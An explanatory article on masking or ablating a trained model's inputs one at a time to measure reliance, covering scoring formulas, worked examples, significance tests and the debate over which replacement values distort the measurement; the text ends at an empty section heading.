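# Masking a trained model's inputs one at a time to measure how much it relies on each

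## What does masking an input measure, and how is it done?

Masking measures how much a trained machine-learning model depends on each of its inputs. An evaluator replaces one input with something meant to carry no information about the case at hand, leaves the others as they are, and records how the model's performance changes. If a system that answers questions about photographs scores almost as well with a grey rectangle in place of each photograph, most of its correct answers do not depend on the photographs. The method dates from 2001, when a statistician tried it on tables of medical and political data. Researchers now use it on systems that combine text, images, video and sound, and many papers call it ablation.

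### The model and its inputs

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the model turns any input of the right form into an output, such as a class label, a sentence or a robot arm movement.

The input often has several separable components, such as a patient's age, an image, or a written instruction. Different kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, are called modalities. A neural network turns each component into a representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers) or a sequence of vectors that stands for the component. An encoder is the part of the network that produces a representation. Fusion is the step that combines the representations, for example by joining the vectors end to end. A projection is a learned layer that maps a representation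 to another width, usually to fit the next part of the network.

Some models pass one image through several encoders, on the theory that each picks up something the others miss. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, write the whole chain for such a model as

Y = LLM( proj( fusion( E1(I), …, En(I) ) ), T )

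where I is the image, T the text of the question, E1 to En the encoders, "proj" the projection, LLM a large language model and Y its answer. Designs vary in the order of the steps, and some give each encoder a projection of its own.

The equation contains more than one component that can be masked, including the vector from a single encoder. Blanking the image I removes visual information from every encoder, so it measures reliance on the picture. Replacing only E2(I) measures reliance on that encoder's representation of the picture, because the other encoders' representations stay intact.

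### The procedure

The basic procedure is short.

1. Take the finished model and a set of held-out items: examples with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on the complete items and record its score, for instance the percentage of correct answers.
3. Mask one component in every item, keep the other components and the weights as they are, and score the model again.
4. Restore that component, mask the next one, and repeat until every component has had its turn.
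5. Compare each masked score with the score on complete items.

An evaluator can replace a masked component with zeros, an average, noise or the same component from another item. The choice can change the result, partly because the training data may not have included such inputs. A model with five input components needs six scoring runs, one with nothing masked and one with each component masked, or somewhat more if the replacement is random and the evaluator averages over several draws.

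Masking a component measures reliance, meaning how much this particular model's performance depends on that component. Training a second model without the component and comparing the two measures something different, because the second model may have made up for the loss in other ways. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the retraining comparison "algorithm reliance", because the two models share only the training algorithm, and they point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on the variable. Retraining also takes far more compute. Fine-tuning one five-encoder model took Wang and colleagues about 95 GPU-hours on A100 chips, and the retraining comparison would need a new run for every component left out.

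Masking an input is also narrower than ablation in its older sense, which is removing part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, and researchers still use it for deleting layers or neurons from a network. Those deletions change the network itself, whereas masking an input changes only what passes through it. The distinction is less clear for encoders, because the layers downstream receive the same zeros whether someone blanks an encoder's output or deletes the encoder.

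### From single variables to whole encoders

The method began with random forests. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data, which vote on the answer. The training examples a tree doesn't use, called its "out-of-bag" examples, serve as a test set. In *Random Forests* (2001), Leo Breiman randomly shuffled the values of one variable among a tree's out-of-bag examples, then ran those examples down the tree. He did this for every tree and every variable, compared the forest's votes with the true classes, and reported the percentage increase in the error rate. Shuffling destroys the connection between the variable and the answer but keeps the variable's set of values the same.

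Breiman, who called the approach "only a beginning", applied it to the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, where the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A forest grown on that issue alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest grown on all 16. In his diabetes data, shuffling the second variable raised the error most, followed by the eighth and the sixth. But adding the eighth to a forest that already had the second lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information.

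Fisher and colleagues later restated the procedure so that it applies to any prediction model. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, masked whole modalities instead of single variables by replacing each test question's image, or the question itself, with one from another example. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, applied masking inside networks with two branches, one per modality, that exchange information at several fusion layers. They replaced what one branch sends to the other with its average over the training set, so that each branch had only its own modality to use. In a network that recognized hand gestures from colour images and depth readings, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy under this masking and the depth branch lost 1%.

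Recent work applies the same idea to whole encoders and modalities. Wang and colleagues mask entire vision encoders with zeros. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests models that receive video, audio and text about the same object, such as a barking dog, by replacing one of the three with material about a different object.

### Turning the change into a score

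A general definition needs two terms from statistics. A loss is a number for how bad one prediction is, and the risk of a model f is its average loss over all the cases it might meet:

R(f) = E[ loss( f(X1, …, XM), Y ) ]

*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) defines the importance of an input component as the masked risk minus the ordinary risk. The ordinary risk is the model's average loss. The masked risk is its average loss when the component is replaced with a random draw from the values that component takes, made independently of the rest of the item. To estimate the importance, one draws K replacements for each of N test items and averages the N × K changes in loss.

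Merrick adds a confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, and notes that it can cover two different kinds of uncertainty. One interval covers the variation from the random replacements, with the test items held fixed. The other also covers the variation from which items ended up in the test set. Many redraws on a small test set will narrow the first interval but leave the second wide, so "± 0.2" is hard to interpret without knowing which interval it is.

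When the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and the importance becomes the plain drop in accuracy:

drop = acc(full) − acc(masked)

The other common scores start from the same two measurements and divide.

Model reliance, from Fisher and colleagues, is a ratio of losses:

model reliance = loss after scrambling ÷ original loss

A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the component carries no information, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss does not change. The two losses can also be subtracted instead of divided. One way to estimate the scrambled loss is to pair every item with the component from every other item, which takes 999,000 predictions for 1,000 items. Another is to split the data in half and exchange the component between the halves, which takes 1,000 predictions. Breiman's single shuffle is closely related to both methods.

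The conditional utilization rate divides the drop by the accuracy of the full model:

conditional utilization rate = ( acc(full) − acc(masked) ) ÷ acc(full)

Wu and colleagues introduced this fraction for the separate branches of their networks, and Wang and colleagues applied it to the whole model. Al Nazi and colleagues use it too, under the name "normalized reliance".

The perceptual score is the average drop over the test items, divided by a constant Z:

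perceptual score = ( acc(full) − acc(shuffled) ) ÷ Z

Gat and colleagues offer two choices of Z and recommend looking at both. Task-normalization sets Z to 1 minus the accuracy of a "majority vote" classifier, which always gives the most common training answer. They reason that if this classifier already scores 90%, no component can make much difference in absolute terms, so a small drop may still matter. Model-normalization sets Z to the full model's accuracy, to separate how much a model uses a component from how good the model is. The formula is then the same as for the conditional utilization rate, but Gat and colleagues shuffle the component where Wang and colleagues replace it with zeros.

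The choice of Z can determine which of two models appears to depend more on its images. Gat and colleagues found that shuffling the images in a standard set of questions about photographs lowered the accuracy of LXMERT from 69.0% to 36.5%, and that of a weaker model, LMH, from 54.3% to 27.9%. LXMERT scores much higher than LMH with task-normalization (47.4% against 38.5%), but slightly lower with model-normalization (47.2% against 48.6%).

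A drop of zero means that masking did not change the overall score. The model may ignore the component, another component may have supplied the same information, or gains on some items may have offset losses on others. The score alone does not show which of these happened. For model reliance, the neutral value is 1, not 0.

Negative values, or a model reliance below 1, mean that the model did better with the component masked. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a variable rises with the outcome when it actually falls. Wang and colleagues read negative values as a sign of conflicting or noisy features, and report a value of −16% for one encoder on a group of vision tasks. A value just below zero on a small test set is weaker evidence, because chance alone will produce some.

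### One example, six scores

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test items correctly. Its accuracy falls to 50% when component A is masked and to 78% when component B is masked. Always giving the most common answer would be correct 40% of the time. If the loss is the error rate, it is 20% for the full model, 50% with A masked, and 22% with B masked.

| Score | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
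| Plain drop in accuracy | 80 − 50 = 30 points | 80 − 78 = 2 points |
| Percentage rise in error | 30 ÷ 20 = 150% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Model reliance | 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 | 22 ÷ 20 = 1.1 |
| Conditional utilization rate | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |
| Perceptual score, task-normalized | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 2 ÷ 60 = 3.3% |
| Perceptual score, model-normalized | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |

Every row puts A ahead of B, but the gap varies widely: 28 points in plain accuracy, 35 points in the conditional utilization rate, about 47 points in the task-normalized perceptual score, and 140 points in the rise in error. In all four, A's score is fifteen times B's, because each measure divides both drops by the same number. For model reliance, however, A's 2.5 is only about 2.3 times B's 1.1, so comparing the raw ratios makes the components seem much closer than they are. Subtracting 1 from each ratio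 gives 1.5 and 0.1, which restores the factor of fifteen.

To interpret these percentages, we also need a rough maximum for each measure. If masking a component left this model no better than always giving the most common answer, accuracy would drop by 40 points, which is 50% on the conditional utilization rate and 67% on the task-normalized score. A's conditional utilization rate of 37.5% is three quarters of that 50%.

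Model reliance is a ratio of losses, so it becomes very sensitive as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a better model scores 98% and falls to 96% without B. The drop is again 2 points and the conditional utilization rate hardly changes, at 2.0%, but the error rises from 2% to 4%, so model reliance is 2.0 instead of 1.1. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the purpose, since someone who cares about failures will want to know that they have doubled. It is safest to publish the two accuracies and the majority-class accuracy, because readers can work out every score in the table from these three numbers.

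### Which answers changed

All of these scores compare totals, which can change little even when many individual answers change. Because the model answers the same items with and without the component, an evaluator can track each item. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, write the share of items the model gets right both times as p11, right only with the component as p10, right only without it as p01, and wrong both times as p00. Accuracy is p11 + p10 with the component and p11 + p01 without it, so the net drop is p10 − p01.

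Suppose masking component B in the example changes the model's answer from right to wrong on 6% of the items and from wrong to right on 4%. The 1,000 items then divide as follows.

| | Right with B masked | Wrong with B masked |
|---|---|---|
| Right with B present | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong with B present | 40 | 160 |

The net drop is 2 points, but masking B changed whether 100 answers were correct, or 10% of the test. This count can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, because the same accuracies could result from as few as 20 changes, if every change were from correct to wrong, or as many as 420, if all 200 of the model's errors became correct and 220 correct answers became wrong.

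Xun and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese medical licensing examinations, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered the accuracy of Hulu-Med 4B, a small model built for medicine, by 0.3 percentage points. Yet the model answered 8.3% of the questions correctly only with the image and 8.0% correctly only without it, so removing the images changed whether its answer was correct on 16.3% of them.

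The paired table is also the proper basis for a significance test. Quinn McNemar published one in 1947 for exactly this kind of data, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) follows earlier work by Dietterich in preferring it to a plain comparison of two proportions. The test uses only the items whose outcome changed. If masking had no systematic effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, like the tosses of a fair coin. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the statistic as

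( m10 − m01 ) ÷ √( m10 + m01 )

where m10 and m01 are the numbers of items that were right only with the component and right only without it. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unusual under chance. For B the result is 20 ÷ √100 = 2.0, which is borderline: the normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.046, and the exact calculation with coin tosses about 0.057. Had the same 2-point drop come from 20 losses and no gains, the statistic would be about 4.5 and there would be little room for doubt. For Hulu-Med 4B it is about 0.4, so the images' small net benefit is well within chance.

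Some answers would change even without masking, because many language models give different answers when run twice on the same prompt. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed only the labels of the answer options on 50 reasoning questions, and GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after. Eleven of its answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. But four answers also changed when they repeated the original prompt. An evaluator who wants to attribute changes to masking should therefore run the model twice on the unmasked inputs to measure how much its answers vary anyway.

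The paired table would count the one answer that changed from one wrong answer to another as "wrong both times", which hides the change. A finer measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) defines reliance on a component as the sum of two quantities, averaged over several ways of masking it. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions for each successive word with and without the component. The second is the rise in loss on the correct answer when the component is masked, multiplied by an adjustable weight, with any fall counted as zero. This score can detect that masking made the model less sure of an answer even if the answer stayed the same. But the score can never be negative, so it doesn't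 distinguish a component that makes the model worse from one that helps.

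## What should take the masked input's place?

A model can appear to rely heavily on an input under one replacement and only slightly under another, because the choice of replacement changes what masking measures.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the case, which is the effect masking is meant to measure. "Spoofing" is the addition of misleading information. Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the bus?" and the evaluator replaces the photograph of the bus with one of a kitchen. The model loses the information about the bus, and the kitchen may also lead it to a wrong answer that it would not have given with no photograph at all. The measured drop in performance includes both effects. Ideally, a replacement would remove all the information the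 masked input gives about the case and add none.

### The options

| Replacement | What it tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Performance with every number in the component set to 0 | Zero may be a rare value, or a meaningful one |
| Average | Performance with a typical value | The average may resemble no real example |
| Noise | Performance with a corrupted or meaningless value | Added noise leaves part of the original in place; pure noise is unfamiliar |
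| Blank or mask token | Performance with a visible gap | The gap's colour, shape or length can carry information |
| Random draw from other examples | Performance with a realistic but unrelated value | The value may contradict the other inputs, or happen to suit the right answer |
| Draw conditional on the other inputs | Performance with a value that fits the other inputs | The value keeps whatever the other inputs already reveal |
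| Loss-minimizing constant | The best performance possible with one fixed value | Someone has to find the constant, and it may favour common answers |

Zeros are the easiest choice, but what a zero means depends on the component. It is the typical value in a table whose columns all average zero, and black in a photograph. In an encoder's output, it may be a value the encoder never produces, and zeros inserted before a projection may no longer be zeros after it. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses zeros when one modality is missing but not when all of them are. A model that receives only zeros gives the same answer every time, and that answer can depend on chance factors such as its random starting weights. When every modality is missing, *SHAPE* therefore replaces the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

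Replacing an input with its average keeps it at roughly its usual scale, but the average can be a value that never occurs. For example, a sensor that reads −1 and +1 equally often has an average of 0, and the average of thousands of photographs is a featureless blur.

An evaluator can replace the component with random noise or add noise to it. Li and Janson class added noise as only a "partial" ablation because the original value is still present. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a model tolerant of small disturbances may show no drop under added noise even though it relies heavily on the component. A small drop under added noise is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the component.

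Evaluators usually hide part of an image or some words in a text by replacing them with a blank. In images, the blank is normally a grey or black patch. In text, it is often a mask token, a special symbol used in the early training of some language models. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also skip the masked words instead.

The patch that covers an object can itself suggest an answer, through its colour or its outline. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the prairie grouse in photographs of that bird, a network often labelled the picture "black grouse". Similarly, a pair of sunglasses blacked out precisely along its edges still looks like a pair of sunglasses. To measure the effect of the outline, they masked the main object in photographs that the network had classified correctly. They then cut each mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite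 corner, and masked the photographs again. The rearranged mask covers the same number of pixels but no longer has the object's outline.

The comparison needs a method that does not reveal the object's outline, and they built one, called layer masking. It carries the mask through the network's layers and, at each layer, fills the masked cells near the edge with averages of their unmasked neighbours, so that the network receives neither a patch colour nor a sharp border. Breaking up the mask should raise accuracy, since it usually exposes some of the object. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey patches than with layer masking, which suggests that the intact patch had already revealed what the object was. The patch's colour probably helped, because many obelisks are grey and many sunglasses black. This makes a model seem to rely less on the object, and more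 on the background, than it does.

Masking a whole photograph avoids the outline problem, but masking a whole component can still leak information in other ways. For example, replacing every word of a text with a mask token preserves the text's length.

### Random draws that happen to be right

The advantage of a random draw from other examples, also called permutation or shuffling, is that every value is real. A swap uses a chosen example instead, such as another patient's chest radiograph.

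The weakness of a random draw is that it may come from an example with the same correct answer. Hu and colleagues measured how much this matters by restricting the draw. Their "in-class" permutation takes the replacement from an example with the same label, and their "out-class" permutation takes it from an example with a different one. They tried both on models that classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral from the text and an attached picture. For one of these models the results, as a percentage of its full accuracy, were:

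| Source of the replacement text | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any tweet | 65.0% |
| A tweet with the same label | −0.04% |
| A tweet with a different label | 97.3% |

Shuffling the pictures lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, so the 65% doesn't mean that the pictures account for the other third or so. If the three labels are equally common, a third of the random draws have the right label by luck, and two thirds of 97.3 is 64.9, which accounts for nearly all of the overall score. With fewer possible answers, lucky draws are more common, and an ordinary permutation understates the model's reliance by more.

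Drawing the replacement from another example with the same label does not always preserve the answer. Hu and colleagues also tested models that receive two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One model still lost 42.4% of its accuracy when they replaced the second sentence with one from another pair with the same label. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a sentence that contradicts its original partner need not contradict a new one.

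### Lost information or a strange input?

The main objection to masking is that almost any replacement can make the input out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Training shapes a model's outputs only for inputs like the training examples, and its outputs for other inputs are a by-product of its design and starting weights. If a masked input is out of distribution, the drop in performance combines the effect of losing information with the effect of the input being unlike the training data.

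An experiment by Balasubramanian and Feizi shows how large that reaction can be. They divided photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. Accuracy fell faster when they blacked out squares at random than when they started with the most important ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Averaged over all amounts of masking, it was about 18% with random squares and 34% with the most important squares first. They attribute this to the scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, both of which are among the network's possible answers. With layer masking, accuracy was lower when the most important squares went first, as expected, at 48% compared with 58% for random squares.

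Random draws have the advantage that each value is real, but a real value can still form an impossible combination with the other inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women, so the measured importance of pregnancy depends partly on what the model predicts for pregnant men.

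They tested the effect with data for which they knew the right answer. Each of ten variables took values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome followed the formula

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The variables were independent, except that in half of the tests x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear regression, and ranked the variables by how much shuffling each one raised the error. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

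For a linear model, the expected rise in squared error from shuffling a variable is 2β² times the sum of its squared deviations from its mean, where β is the variable's coefficient. All ten variables have the same spread, so the ranking should follow the coefficients: x10 first, x9 next, then a tie among x1 to x5, with x6 last. The correlation between x1 and x2 should not affect the ranking.

When all the variables were independent, the three kinds of model matched this ranking. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still matched it, but the random forest and the neural network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. In a further test with 100 to 5,000 observations, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

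Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation, or predicting for cases beyond the data. In their simpler example, the outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is strongly correlated with x1. The training points lie along the diagonal of a square plot, and the two corners where one variable is high and the other is low are nearly empty. Shuffling x2 scatters the points over the whole square, including those corners.

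A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. A box that covers an empty corner must also extend far enough to include some training points, which lie toward one end of the diagonal or the other. Changing only x2 can therefore move a case into a box whose average comes from very different cases, which changes the prediction and makes x2 appear to matter. Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied far more in the empty corners than near the data, and that variation adds to the apparent importance of any input the evaluator shuffles.

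Linear regression had an advantage in this comparison because the true relation was linear, so extending a straight line into the empty corners gave the right answer. The result does not show that linear models are safe in general. The forest's predictions really do change with x2 in the empty corners, so its score isn't exactly false. But such cases never occur, so the score is a poor guide to what the forest relies on in use.

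### Retraining as a test of the objection

A year earlier, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had measured how much of a drop in accuracy could come from the input being strange. (This is Sara Hooker; Mentch's co-author is Giles Hooker.) They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network scored 76.68% on complete photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant average colour, the trained network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to guessing. But new networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage averaged 63.53% over five runs.

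The damaged photographs therefore still contained enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so missing information cannot explain most of the finished network's collapse. Hooker and colleagues based a benchmark on retraining and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It tests methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the network, and measures how far accuracy falls.

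The gap between 0.5% and 63.53% can't all be put down to strangeness, because a new network can also learn to use different features of the image. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates this. It has 16 variables that share a strong common noise, and four of them also carry a weak signal about the answer. When they removed the 12 variables without a signal first, a finished linear model lost accuracy quickly, while a retrained one lost none until they started removing the signal variables. Hooker and colleagues took the early loss as a sign that masking without retraining misleads. But a linear model can lose accuracy from masking a variable only if it gives that variable some weight, and here the 12 variables are useful for estimating the common noise and subtracting it. The finished model did rely on them, and the retrained model learned to predict the answer without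 them. Retraining fixes the strangeness, but it doesn't measure how much the original model relies on its inputs.

Retraining does not remove every artefact of the mask. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed importance maps in ways that could add no information about the model, yet the maps' ROAR scores often improved. They attribute the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry masks.

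### Whose reaction is it?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that masked inputs cause problems but reject the usual reason. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the evaluator changed the input and this changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

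Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the model has learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input the output depends largely on the designer's settings and the random seed that fixed the starting weights. They imagine training BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, and then measuring each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every masked input is then a lone mask token, so the model gives the same prediction for all of them. Every importance score uses that prediction, even though it cannot come from the training data, which never contained the token.

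This argument holds even if the measurement is "true of the model". Two models that differ only in their seeds could learn the same things, yet their measured reliance on an input could differ because they react differently to a blank.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two text-classification tasks, then used each method to remove the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. They took a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the input was less unfamiliar to the model. The two best methods were using the mask token and using a setting that stops the rest of the network from reading the removed words. On one task, replacing words with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Deleting the words and closing up the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy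 by up to 4.72 points more than the best method did. Using a language model to propose plausible words and averaging over them was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

### Replacements that fit the other inputs

One remedy is to draw the replacement only from values that could occur alongside the other inputs. Statisticians call this a conditional draw. In the pregnancy example, a man's record would always keep "not pregnant", and only women's records would change.

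*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Fisher and colleagues proposed.

1. Convert each variable to a normal (bell-shaped) scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the variable to be masked from all the others, and record the residual, the part that the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
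4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The conversion in step 1 matters because shuffling residuals on the original scale can still produce points outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new values follow the same joint distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the data. Roughly, a Gaussian copula means that the variables are jointly normal once each is converted to a normal scale.

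In a rerun of Hooker and Mentch's test with 2,000 observations, ordinary shuffling again overrated x1 and x2 for the random forest, but this time not for the neural network. The network's scores stayed close to those for independent variables, so shuffling does not always cause this overrating in neural networks. The network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forest.

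The effect was much larger in a set of 506 records of house prices in the Boston area. The model that went wrong here was a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of about 84, so with that input shuffled, the model was far worse than one that used no inputs. With the conditional method, the rise in error was 0.72 for the zoning variable, and for the local crime rate it fell from about 95 to 0.65. The results for the random forest, which had been the problem in the simulation, changed much less. How badly a model extrapolates depends on the data as well as on the kind of model.

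A drawback of conditional replacement is that it measures only what the other inputs do not already supply. If x1 largely determines x2, a replacement value of x2 that fits x1 is close to the original, so the model's prediction hardly changes. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that ordinary shuffling gives a score proportional to β² times the variable's total variance, while conditional replacement gives one proportional to β² times the variance that remains once the other variables are known.

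In the simulation, the correct score for x1 under ordinary shuffling is 0.1667. Under conditional replacement, with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.0332, or about a fifth as large. That ratio is close to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the share of a variable's variance that would remain after conditioning on the other if both were normal. x1 still has a coefficient of 1, but it now scores lower than x7, whose coefficient is 0.5. In the extreme case, if a table recorded the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, both columns would have a conditional score of zero, even if the model's predictions depended only on temperature. A low conditional score therefore means the component adds little beyond the others, but the model may still rely on it heavily.

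The method also needs a good description of how the inputs depend on one another. That is feasible for a table with a dozen columns, but an image or a sentence requires a generative model, which can put back what the evaluator removed. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, if a dog's snout is masked, a model that fills the gap with the most likely content may draw another snout.

### The least harmful constant

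Li and Janson take a different approach to spoofing. They ask how well the model could possibly do without the component, and replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage. In symbols, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ loss( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the model's ordinary output for the input X, and M(X, a) is its output when a takes the component's place. The loss here measures the distance from the model's own ordinary output, though one can also measure it from the correct answer. They call the method optimal ablation.

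Li and Janson prove that no replacement unrelated to the input can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Zeros and the mean are constants themselves, so they cannot do better than the optimal one either. Since all of these methods remove the same information, Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond what the optimal constant does must be spoofing.

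By that standard, the common methods mostly measure spoofing. Li and Janson tested the internal parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median part, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean replacement, 17.7% as much as a random draw, and 11.1% as much as zeros. They also compared each method's ranking of the parts with the ranking from a swap that changed only the names in the sentence, and found a rank correlation of 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zeros.

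The same definition works for the vector from an encoder, but finding the constant requires a search. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent, which requires access to the model's internals. The resulting constant does little harm on average, but it may still be unfamiliar to the model. It may, for example, nudge the output toward common answers. The result also describes the best the model could do with a well-chosen constant, whereas a user whose camera fails will probably send it a black frame.

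### Making the mask familiar

The most direct remedy is to include masked inputs in training. Hase and colleagues added to each batch of training examples a copy of every example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between methods of removal also almost disappeared. This strongly supports the out-of-distribution objection, because the methods remove the same words and differ mainly in what they put in the words' place.

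Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined the method of training with masks. They left half of each batch complete and masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. They also tested models on fully masked texts, where the only usable information is the text's length and how common each answer is. A model should at least match the score for always giving the most common answer. Models trained with masks did, but models with ordinary training scored lower, a clear sign that they were reacting to the unfamiliar input. Training with masks took up to about twice as many passes through the training data, and on two artificial tasks it occasionally failed to converge.

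Some multimodal systems are already trained this way for practical reasons. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that predicts brain activity in people watching videos by combining three existing models' representations of the video's text, sound and images. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes a version trained with modality dropout, which sets each modality to zero with a probability of 0.3 but always leaves at least one. The dropout is meant to let the model handle a silent film or a podcast, and to keep it from relying too much on one modality. If the system redraws the choices for all three modalities whenever they all come up masked, about 35% of the training inputs are complete, 45% lack one modality and 19% lack two. Zeroing a modality in the finished model therefore gives it a kind of input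 that was common in its training.

Only people who control the training can use this remedy, and they have to choose the replacement in advance. A model trained with zeros may still react badly to an average or a swap. Training with masks also changes how much the model relies on its inputs. Modality dropout is meant to reduce reliance on any one modality, so we cannot use the result to work out how much a model trained without it would have relied on that modality. Masks can also still leak information to a model that has been trained with them. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a network whose training had included grey patches, and found that it tolerated them well but still used the outline of the patch to identify sunglasses.

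### When the choice matters most

The choice of replacement affects some tests far more than others. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the same design as GPT-2 small and identified the small set of internal parts that contributed most to each predicted word. He then ran two tests with three replacements: zeros, the part's average output, and its output for a different input. One test replaced only the chosen parts, and the other replaced everything else.

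| Test | Zeros | Average | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chosen parts: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the chosen parts: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When Oskin removed a few important parts, the three replacements gave results within seven points of each other. When he removed nearly everything else, the chosen parts looked several times as capable with zeros as with the other replacements. His explanation is that most of what this model computes at a given position lowers the score of the word it finally predicts. Zeros remove that effect along with everything else, so the predicted word can score higher than in the intact model.

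The close agreement in the first test is compatible with Li and Janson's result, where the choice of replacement changed the damage several times over. Oskin counted how often the top prediction changed after removing the most influential parts, while Li and Janson measured how far the whole output moved after removing each part in turn. A prediction can flip under all three replacements even if one of them does much more damage than the others, so plain accuracy is probably less sensitive to the replacement than a score built on loss or probabilities.

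Both experiments concern internal parts, but the same difference arises with inputs. Masking one of five encoders leaves most of the model's input as it was in training, but when four are masked to find out what the fifth can do alone, the model runs mostly on replacement values. An evaluator who reports the result for the fifth encoder alone should therefore measure it with at least two different replacements.

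## How do unequal sizes and projection layers distort the comparison?

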